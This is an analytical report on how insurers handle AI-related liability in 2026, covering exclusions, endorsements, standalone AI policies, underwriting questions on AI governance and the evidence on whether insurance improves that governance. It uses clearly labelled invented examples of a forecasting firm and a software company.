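A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI errors. Cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology, according to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick. A client's claim over defective software may be an E&O claim whether or not the software used AI. American courts generally read ambiguous wording against the insurer that drafted it. But the insured firm may have to fight for payment, and the insurer can change the wording at renewal.

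In *AI Risk 2026*, Aon describes three ways in which insurers are replacing silence.

- Selective exclusions. Insurers draft AI endorsements and attach them case by case, particularly where the exposure is severe or poorly understood. Some exclude AI openly. Aon warns that others look like clarifications but narrow what the policy used to cover.
- Affirmative cover in existing policies. An endorsement to an E&O, cyber, media or employment policy states that it covers certain AI losses. This avoids disputes between separate policies and gives buyers access to the larger limits of established markets. Aon warns that some of these endorsements also add exclusions or narrow the main promise of cover.
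- Standalone AI policies. These cover defined risks such as hallucinations or a model that underperforms. Aon says that capacity is limited and coverage narrow.

An affirmative grant of cover may be worth little. QBE's endorsement on fines under the EU AI Act, for example, caps cover at 2.5% of the policy limit, which is $250,000 on a $10 million policy.

Standalone policies offer limits from $2 million to $50 million, at premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Armilla, a specialist AI insurance firm, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and AIUC offers $50 million. These limits would be ample for many small vendors, but Kalinich told the Senate that the limits available in 2025 were too small for larger clients.

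Armilla sells liability insurance, whereas Munich Re's aiSure backs a guarantee that an AI vendor gives its customers about how well its model will perform. aiSure dates from 2018. Aon lists AXA XL among the standalone products, but Leung and colleagues classify its offering as an endorsement to a cyber policy.

The supply of AI insurance is growing. In February 2025 Aon counted eight insurers with AI-specific policies or endorsements, and by June 2026 Leung and colleagues had identified 14 such products. Their count relies largely on insurers' public statements, so it doesn't show how readily insurers will pay claims.

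### One client loss under three wordings

In this invented example, Rowan Analytics uses AI to tell retailers how much stock to order. A faulty forecast, which a Rowan analyst had reviewed and approved, leads one client to buy far too much and lose $3 million. Rowan is liable for the full amount, and its E&O policy has a $10 million limit and a $250,000 retention. The example leaves out defence costs and assumes that the insurer deducts the retention before applying any sublimit.

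| Wording | Insurer pays | Rowan pays |
|---|---|---|
| Silent on AI, and the insurer accepts the claim | $2.75 million | $250,000 |
| "Solely or materially" exclusion, and it applies | Nothing | $3 million |
| AI endorsement with a $1 million sublimit | $1 million | $2 million |

The analyst's approval helps Rowan argue that the algorithm did not "solely" make the decision. It helps much less with the word "materially", because the analyst changed nothing. If the exclusion applies and Rowan has a standalone policy with a $2 million limit, Rowan still has to pay at least $1 million itself.

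The value of the endorsement depends on the wording it replaces. It leaves Rowan $1 million better off than the exclusion would, but $1.75 million worse off than a silent policy under which the insurer would have paid, even though the insurer can describe the endorsement as AI cover. Rowan might still prefer the endorsement if the alternative is years of litigation over a silent policy. The endorsement is worth less if defence costs count against the sublimit.

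According to Aon's *Cyber and E&O*, Matt Chmel, Aon's head of cyber for North America, advises anyone developing AI to buy professional liability or technology E&O cover. This advice is sensible but incomplete, as Rowan had E&O insurance in all three cases.

### Adding AI language to a D&O policy

Aon's advice on D&O wording seems to have changed. In April 2024 Aon recommended broadening the definitions of "Loss" and "Insured Person" and amending exclusions to "carve back" (restore) cover for AI. In January 2026 Aon's Tim Fletcher warned companies that adding specific AI language to a D&O policy could inadvertently limit their cover.

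The two pieces of advice are compatible because they concern different kinds of amendment. If a broker drafts them well, the 2024 changes can only add cover. A wider definition of "Insured Person" could cover a head of AI who isn't formally an officer. A wider definition of "Loss" could include more of the costs of responding to a regulator. A carve-back to the usual bodily injury exclusion might make clear that the exclusion doesn't apply when investors sue because an AI diagnostic tool harmed patients and its maker's shares fell.

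Fletcher's warning applies to language that describes which AI claims the policy covers. An ordinary D&O policy already covers investor suits over misleading statements, whatever the subject. Suppose a company adds a clause confirming cover for statements about "the company's own AI products". If investors then sue over the effect of another company's AI, as Reddit's did over Google's, the insurer could argue that the clause was meant to limit AI cover to those statements. A company can reduce this risk by stating that the new clause adds to existing cover and doesn't restrict it, but it may be safer to leave good general wording unchanged.

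### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted one of the broadest AI exclusions, for its D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, a 2025 article by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, reproduces the text. It removes cover for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" four groups of things:

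- "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone
- the insured's statements about AI, including its business plans and its assessment of AI risks
- violations of laws that regulate AI or disclosures about it
- any demand or legal requirement that the company investigate or respond to AI risks.

The first group expressly includes any product or service that incorporates AI, promises made by a chatbot, and inadequate AI policies or training. The E&O version could remove most of the cover bought by a software firm that builds AI into everything it sells. On a D&O policy, the exclusion could apply to AI-washing suits and oversight claims. It could also apply to a suit like Reddit's, because it includes AI used "by any person or entity".

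The definition of AI is also broad, covering any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives", how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It closely follows a definition that the OECD wrote for public policy, not for deciding insurance claims. An insurer could try to apply it to a spam filter or a credit score. Hunton expects disputes because few of the people who sell policies, handle claims or judge cases understand how such systems work.

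Leung and colleagues argue that AI exclusions in D&O policies largely restate existing law on AI washing, because liability policies have never covered deliberate deception. This understates the effect of the exclusions, because the usual fraud exclusion applies only after a final court ruling. Under Berkley's wording, a company in Innodata's position could have to pay for its own defence even if it won.

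It isn't clear whether the exclusion is in use. Hunton wrote in 2025 that Berkley had introduced it for these products. Leung and colleagues list it as form PC 51380 and say Berkley filed it with regulators in late 2025, whereas Tom's Hardware called it a "potential" exclusion that November. None of these sources identifies a policy that contains it or a claim that Berkley has refused because of it. A filing allows an insurer to use a form but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, told regulators it had "no plans to implement" the AI exclusions it had proposed.

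### How far exclusions have spread

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage under products cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that a lawyer who handles coverage disputes has seen more insurers file to use them. The exclusions don't change E&O policies, so they wouldn't affect a claim like the one against Rowan.

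Aon wrote in *AI Risk 2026* that insurers across the market were "not responding with broad exclusions or sharp retrenchment". Executives at Gallagher, a rival broker, also said in 2026 that insurers had not introduced broad AI exclusions in D&O, but the executives expected exclusions eventually (Snape, *Are AI exclusions in D&O becoming inevitable?*).

Fenwick disagrees, reporting that several insurers have introduced "absolute" AI exclusions in D&O, employment and fiduciary policies. In professional liability, Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 insurers moved from policies that didn't mention AI to ones that either expressly cover it or absolutely exclude it. Leung and colleagues also found exclusions for AI-generated drawings, specifications and code in E&O policies for architects and engineers. *Why your clients probably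 aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions were still spreading through E&O and general liability in November 2026.

Yet most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Aon's statement is therefore defensible as a description of the typical policy, especially in D&O, but too reassuring for a technology or professional firm renewing its E&O cover. None of these accounts is based on a count of policies in force. Policyholders' lawyers see the worst wordings, and Aon has reason to present insurers as willing to provide cover.

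Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (2026) quotes a clause from an actual policy, without naming the insurer, that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. If a consultant used a chatbot only to edit a report's prose and the client later sued over an arithmetical error the consultant had made without AI, the insurer could still invoke the clause. Haynes Boone advises policyholders to have the clause deleted or, failing that, to replace linking words such as "in any way involving" with "for", so that it excludes only claims for the negligent use of AI.

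## What underwriters ask about AI governance

A company's chance of getting an AI exclusion deleted depends partly on what it tells the underwriter, the person at the insurer who sets the price and terms. Most D&O and E&O policies last a year, so the two sides discuss this at every renewal.

### How a renewal works

The company first completes an application, which for E&O cover is usually a form about its services, revenue, contracts and past claims. For a listed company's D&O policy, the insurer relies heavily on public filings and often treats them as part of the application, so an exaggerated claim about AI in an annual report can mislead the insurer as well as investors. Many forms still include few questions about AI. *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow, describes AI exposure as growing faster than insurers can adapt their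 underwriting questionnaires.

The broker may then arrange an underwriting meeting, where the finance chief or general counsel answers questions, often from several insurers at once. Large companies need several because they buy cover in layers. A primary insurer might pay the first $10 million of a loss, and "excess" insurers pay the amounts above that. A small firm buying E&O cover may have no meeting, leaving the underwriter to rely mostly on the form.

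The underwriter then sends a quotation that sets out the premium, limit, retention and endorsements. It may list a new AI exclusion only by form number and title. Fenwick warns that insurers can also narrow cover through revised definitions and application questions, so looking for a clause with "AI" in its name isn't enough.

The broker then negotiates. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests asking the insurer to define "AI" and "use", and to exempt incidental use and ordinary risks such as negligence from any exclusion. The broker can also approach another insurer, though few companies switch. In the second quarter of 2026, 96% of the primary D&O policies that Aon tracks for US listed companies renewed with the same insurer, according to Risk & Insurance's *Primary D&O Pricing Firms Up at Midyear* (2026).

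### What a false answer can cost

An insurer that discovers a false answer may be able to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. Under section 3105 of New York's Insurance Law, the insurer must show that it would have refused to make the contract if it had known the truth. Section 331 of California's Insurance Code is harsher and allows rescission even when the company concealed something by accident.

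Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer can refuse every claim and keep the premium if a business misdescribes its risk deliberately or recklessly. If the business was careless and the insurer would have charged more had it known the facts, the insurer can reduce the claim to match the share of the full premium that the business paid. A firm that paid £60,000 for cover that should have cost £100,000 would receive 60% of its claim.

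The best-known recent case concerns cyber insurance. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Within two months the company agreed to rescind the policy.

A consultancy that writes "a person reviews all AI output" on its E&O application takes a similar risk, because one unreviewed spreadsheet makes the statement false. It would do better to list the kinds of work that staff review and the kinds they don't.

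Many D&O policies protect directors who didn't know that a colleague's answer was false, and insurers often agree never to rescind Side A cover.

### The topics and the evidence

In April 2024, Aon told D&O clients to prepare five topics for underwriting meetings: their use of AI, their reliance on it, financial prospects that depend on it, its governance and oversight, and how they vet disclosures about it. *AI Risk 2026*, also from Aon, lists the evidence that underwriters of AI risk more generally "increasingly expect", repeating governance and adding model testing, third-party oversight, data safeguards, and scenario analysis.

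Aon doesn't publish model answers, but the lawsuits and client claims so far suggest what an underwriter would want to see.

| Topic | What a good answer contains | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | A list of systems, with the purpose, supplier and responsible manager for each | Client claims under E&O; oversight suits |
| Reliance on AI | The operations that would stop if a system failed, and the fallback for each | Client claims; investor suits over hidden dependence |
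| Financial prospects | The revenue or savings expected from AI, and the assumptions behind them | Investor suits over failed forecasts |
| Governance and oversight | A named executive, a board committee, and minutes showing how they handled problems | Derivative suits |
| Vetting of disclosures | A record of who checked each public claim about AI, and against what evidence | AI-washing suits |
| Model testing | Error rates before release and after each change, and what staff did about failures | Client claims for negligence |
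| Third-party oversight | Suppliers' liability caps, their duty to report incidents, and an alternative supplier | Client claims after a supplier's failure |
| Data safeguards | Rules on what staff may enter, access controls, and tests against malicious inputs | Privacy claims, often under cyber cover; clients' confidentiality claims |
| Scenario analysis | The estimated cost of a plausible failure, set against the policy's limit and retention | All of these, because it tests whether the limit is high enough |

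The list of systems is hard to compile because employees use tools that nobody approved. Aon cites figures showing that the use of personal AI accounts for work fell from 78% to 47% in a year, but that still leaves a large gap in any list based on purchase records. Aon also advises companies to map where AI can act without a manager's prior approval. This matters most for E&O, because an agent that can send a client a valuation or move a client's money can cause a loss before anyone checks its work.

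Vetting disclosures bears most directly on the suits that investors have filed, but it protects a company only if someone has the authority to change the disclosure. Suppose Larch Software, the invented company from the D&O example, tells investors that its AI resolves 80% of customer queries without staff. A good file would show when Larch measured this, which customers it included, what counted as "resolved", and which engineer and lawyer approved the statement. That file would make it hard for investors to show that Larch's executives were reckless. But if the engineer had replied that the true figure was 50% and Larch had published 80% anyway, the same file would be the investors' best evidence.

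In an oversight suit, minutes can likewise show that the board had a reporting system and used it, or that it received a warning and did nothing.

Underwriters of employment practices insurance, which pays when workers or job applicants sue an employer, also ask whether a person takes part in hiring decisions or whether software can reject an applicant on its own. "A human is in the loop" is a weak answer unless the company also says at what stage a recruiter looks at the application, how often recruiters overrule the software, and whether it has tested the results for bias. If recruiters have overruled none of the last 10,000 rejections, the software is in effect making the decision. The question is relevant to discrimination claims like those in the Workday case.

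### Chubb's questions

Chubb is one of the few large insurers to have published a list of AI questions. Its one-page checklist, *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* (July 2026), contains questions for companies to ask their brokers, not questions that Chubb asks companies. It covers programme structure, cyber, crime, liability and D&O.

It overlaps with Aon's lists on disclosure and board oversight. Most of the rest concerns policy wording: whether the D&O policy covers regulatory investigations before a claim, which policy covers the loss when AI output costs a customer money, and whether an exclusion for automated decisions applies when AI was only part of the cause. Rowan Analytics, the invented forecasting firm whose analyst approved a faulty AI forecast, would have needed an answer to the last question before buying its policy.

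Chubb suggests asking "What level of board oversight and governance evidence improves underwriting outcomes?" and whether the controls that insurers expect will become binding requirements. As an insurer, Chubb could answer both questions for its own policies, but the checklist doesn't include answers, so a buyer learns that governance may help but not how much is enough.

In a longer guide for risk managers, Chubb says it expects most AI incidents to resemble familiar claims, such as negligent advice or discrimination, but with arguments about fault focusing more on governance and oversight. It also warns that defence costs may rise because AI systems' behaviour is hard to explain. If so, a company with good records could save its insurer money even in a case that it loses.

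### Aon's AI Risk Diagnostic

The diagnostic that Aon launched in July 2026 helps companies assemble this kind of evidence. Clients fill in a secure questionnaire about their AI governance, controls, technology and workforce, and about how they manage each system from development to retirement, according to the product's web page, *AI Risk Diagnostic*.

Aon uses the answers to assess how developed the company's governance, processes and controls are (the maturity analysis) and to identify where AI creates new risks or makes existing ones worse (the risk taxonomy analysis). A company might score well on maturity and still have a serious exposure, for example if it uses a carefully supervised AI system to approve loans. Clients receive an overall maturity score, dashboards, heat maps and a prioritised list of improvements.

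Aon (2026) says the diagnostic aligns with standards from the International Organization for Standardization, the EU AI Act, and the AI Risk Management Framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The EU AI Act is law, whereas the NIST framework is voluntary and organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. This alignment doesn't certify that a company complies with any of the three.

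Aon's description of the assessment as "independent" is overstated, because Aon tells clients that underwriters want evidence of governance, sells a way to produce it, and may earn a commission on the policy that follows. The assessment also starts from the company's own answers. In its launch announcement and on its product page, Aon does not mention an audit of those answers or promise that an insurer will accept the score or reduce a premium because of it.

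The diagnostic may still be useful, especially for a company that has never listed its AI systems. But a written list of gaps obliges the company to act on them, in practice if not in law. If the board reads that nobody tests a high-risk system and does nothing for a year, a shareholder who obtains the document has evidence that the board ignored a warning. The company also can't safely give an underwriter a more favorable account than the one in its own report. A board that commissions the assessment should therefore also budget for fixing the gaps it finds.

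### The case for a "virtuous cycle"

Kalinich told the Senate subcommittee that underwriters are "more willing to extend broader terms" where controls are strong. He called this a "virtuous cycle" in which good governance makes companies easier to insure, which in turn supports innovation and protects consumers.

He was referring only to new AI endorsements, which he said typically carry an additional premium tied to documented controls such as audit trails and checks for bias. On that account, good governance makes a company eligible to buy additional cover. Aon went further in *AI Risk 2026*, stating that companies with mature controls "will secure cleaner terms, greater capacity and more favorable outcomes", but it gave no figures.

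For the cycle to work, underwriters have to ask about AI governance and adjust their terms according to the answers. The adjustments have to be large enough to change how companies behave, and the new behavior has to reduce claims.

There is good evidence that underwriters ask about AI governance. Snape (2026) reports in *Could AI lawsuits expose D&O's pricing problem?* that Nelson Kefauver of the insurer Intact Specialty said brokers face tougher governance questions. The evidence that the answers change policy terms is much weaker.

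In a trade press article about Aon's diagnostic, Rosanes reported that firms without documented AI governance "now face coverage denials at renewal", and attributed this to research by Willis. An earlier article, Recamara's *AI adoption is outpacing governance frameworks, Willis warns*, attributed the same finding to Willis's *Risk and Resilience* review. Neither article says how many firms were denied coverage, which insurers denied it, or whether "denial" meant refusing to renew or adding an exclusion.

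Willis's own announcement, *Leaders must move from caution to control as AI reshapes risk* (2026), is milder, saying only that some insurers are offering affirmative cover and "strengthening underwriting requirements tied to governance and control frameworks". Neither it nor Risk & Insurance's detailed summary of the review, *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026), mentions denials.

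Part of the finding may not have started with Willis. Recamara's article calls the shift away from silent professional liability policies a "structural break". A blog, Smart Insurance AI (2026), used that phrase in April, five weeks before Willis's announcement, and credited it to unnamed "analysts". Some insurers probably have refused firms with poor AI controls, but the claim about denials has too little sourcing to support a general statement about the market.

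### What prices and capacity show

Aon's market data show little sign that insurers are penalizing companies for weak AI governance on a large scale. The table below shows how prices changed for US listed companies whose primary D&O policies renewed with the same limit and deductible (retention). The first-quarter figures come from Aon (2026) and the second-quarter figures from Risk & Insurance.

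| Primary D&O policies, US listed companies | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price change from a year earlier | −0.2% | +0.6% |
| Median price change | 0% | 0% |
| Share with a lower price | 27% | 25% |
| Share with the same price | 42% | 47% |
| Share with a higher price | 31% | 28% |

The small second-quarter increase followed a long fall and was the first in 16 quarters. Aon said the market "appears to be firming". A separate measure, the average price per $1 million of cover, rose 10.7% in the first quarter and fell 1.9% in the second, but it also changes with which companies renew and what limits they buy.

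Aon's *Q1 2026* (2026) market overview described D&O capacity, the amount of cover insurers are willing to sell, as abundant. US prices were flat, except for increases in parts of healthcare and technology, which Aon attributed to more frequent and more expensive claims rather than to poor answers about governance. In Aon's *Q2 2026 Overview*, capacity was still "ample", but Aon reported that underwriters were becoming stricter with companies that had "weaker controls" and remained cautious about AI, among other issues. This is the best support for the virtuous cycle in Aon's market reports, although those controls aren't specific to AI. The same overview quotes an Aon executive saying that AI "has not fundamentally changed pricing patterns – yet", but she was discussing insurers' own use of AI.

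By the third quarter, underwriters were scrutinising D&O more closely than most lines, according to Marsh's global index (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*). Casualty was still the only line in the index to rise in price. Buyers could generally get lower prices, higher limits and better terms.

There is less information about E&O. Aon's overviews rate D&O, cyber, property, casualty and motor insurance but not E&O. Technology companies often buy E&O and cyber cover together, so cyber prices are a rough guide to E&O prices. Hemenway reports that cyber prices fell 4% worldwide in the third quarter and were flat in the United States, where they had been falling. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, summarised a report that said professional liability pricing "may evolve" to reflect the quality of a firm's governance.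 This forecast implies that insurers still rely mainly on sector benchmarks.

Average prices don't rule out lower premiums for companies with good AI governance. Among D&O policies whose price changed in the second quarter, decreases averaged 5.7% and increases averaged 7.4%. Some of that difference could reflect AI governance, but the figures don't show how much. Even if all of it did, the incentive would be modest. If Larch pays $500,000 for its primary policy, the gap between the average decrease and the average increase is $65,500, which would not pay for much of an AI governance team. Policy wording could matter far more, since a single exclusion cost Rowan $2.75 million.

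Abundant capacity also limits what any one insurer can demand. If one underwriter requires documented model testing and a competitor doesn't, the company can switch insurers. Buyers with weak governance can best resist exclusions when insurers most want their business.

### Whether insurers improve governance

Research on D&O insurance supports part of Kalinich's argument. For *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers, actuaries, lawyers and corporate risk managers, and found that underwriters consider governance and try to price it. Underwriters cared less about formal structures than about what they called "culture" and "character", which a maturity score might not capture.

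But the two scholars' companion article, *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), found that insurers almost never monitored companies or helped them prevent losses after selling them a policy. This is a serious weakness for AI, because a system can change many times between renewals.

Later work suggests that D&O prices do carry information about risk. Martin Boyer and Léa Stern (2014) studied newly listed Canadian companies and found that insurers charged more to those whose shares later performed badly. This shows that insurers had some skill at spotting risky companies, but not that they made any of them safer.

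Scholars disagree about whether insurers can improve AI governance. Anat Lior, in *Insuring AI* (2022), argued that insurers can help regulate AI through premiums and policy conditions. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that insurers require evidence of AI governance, much as cyber insurers require minimum security. By contrast, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurers have done little to improve their customers' security and that AI insurers would face similar obstacles.

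The sceptics have the better evidence for now. Neither Aon nor any insurer appears to have published data linking companies' answers about AI governance to their later AI claims. Such a study would need several years of claims, and few have been made so far. It would also need to account for how much AI each company uses, because the heaviest users may have both the most elaborate governance and the most claims.

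Clients' answers to underwriters' questions about AI governance could be compared with their claims. In 2023 Aon's rival Marsh McLennan did this for cyber security questionnaires and found that some controls were associated with far fewer incidents than others. Aon handles both applications and claims for many clients, so it is well placed to try the same for AI.
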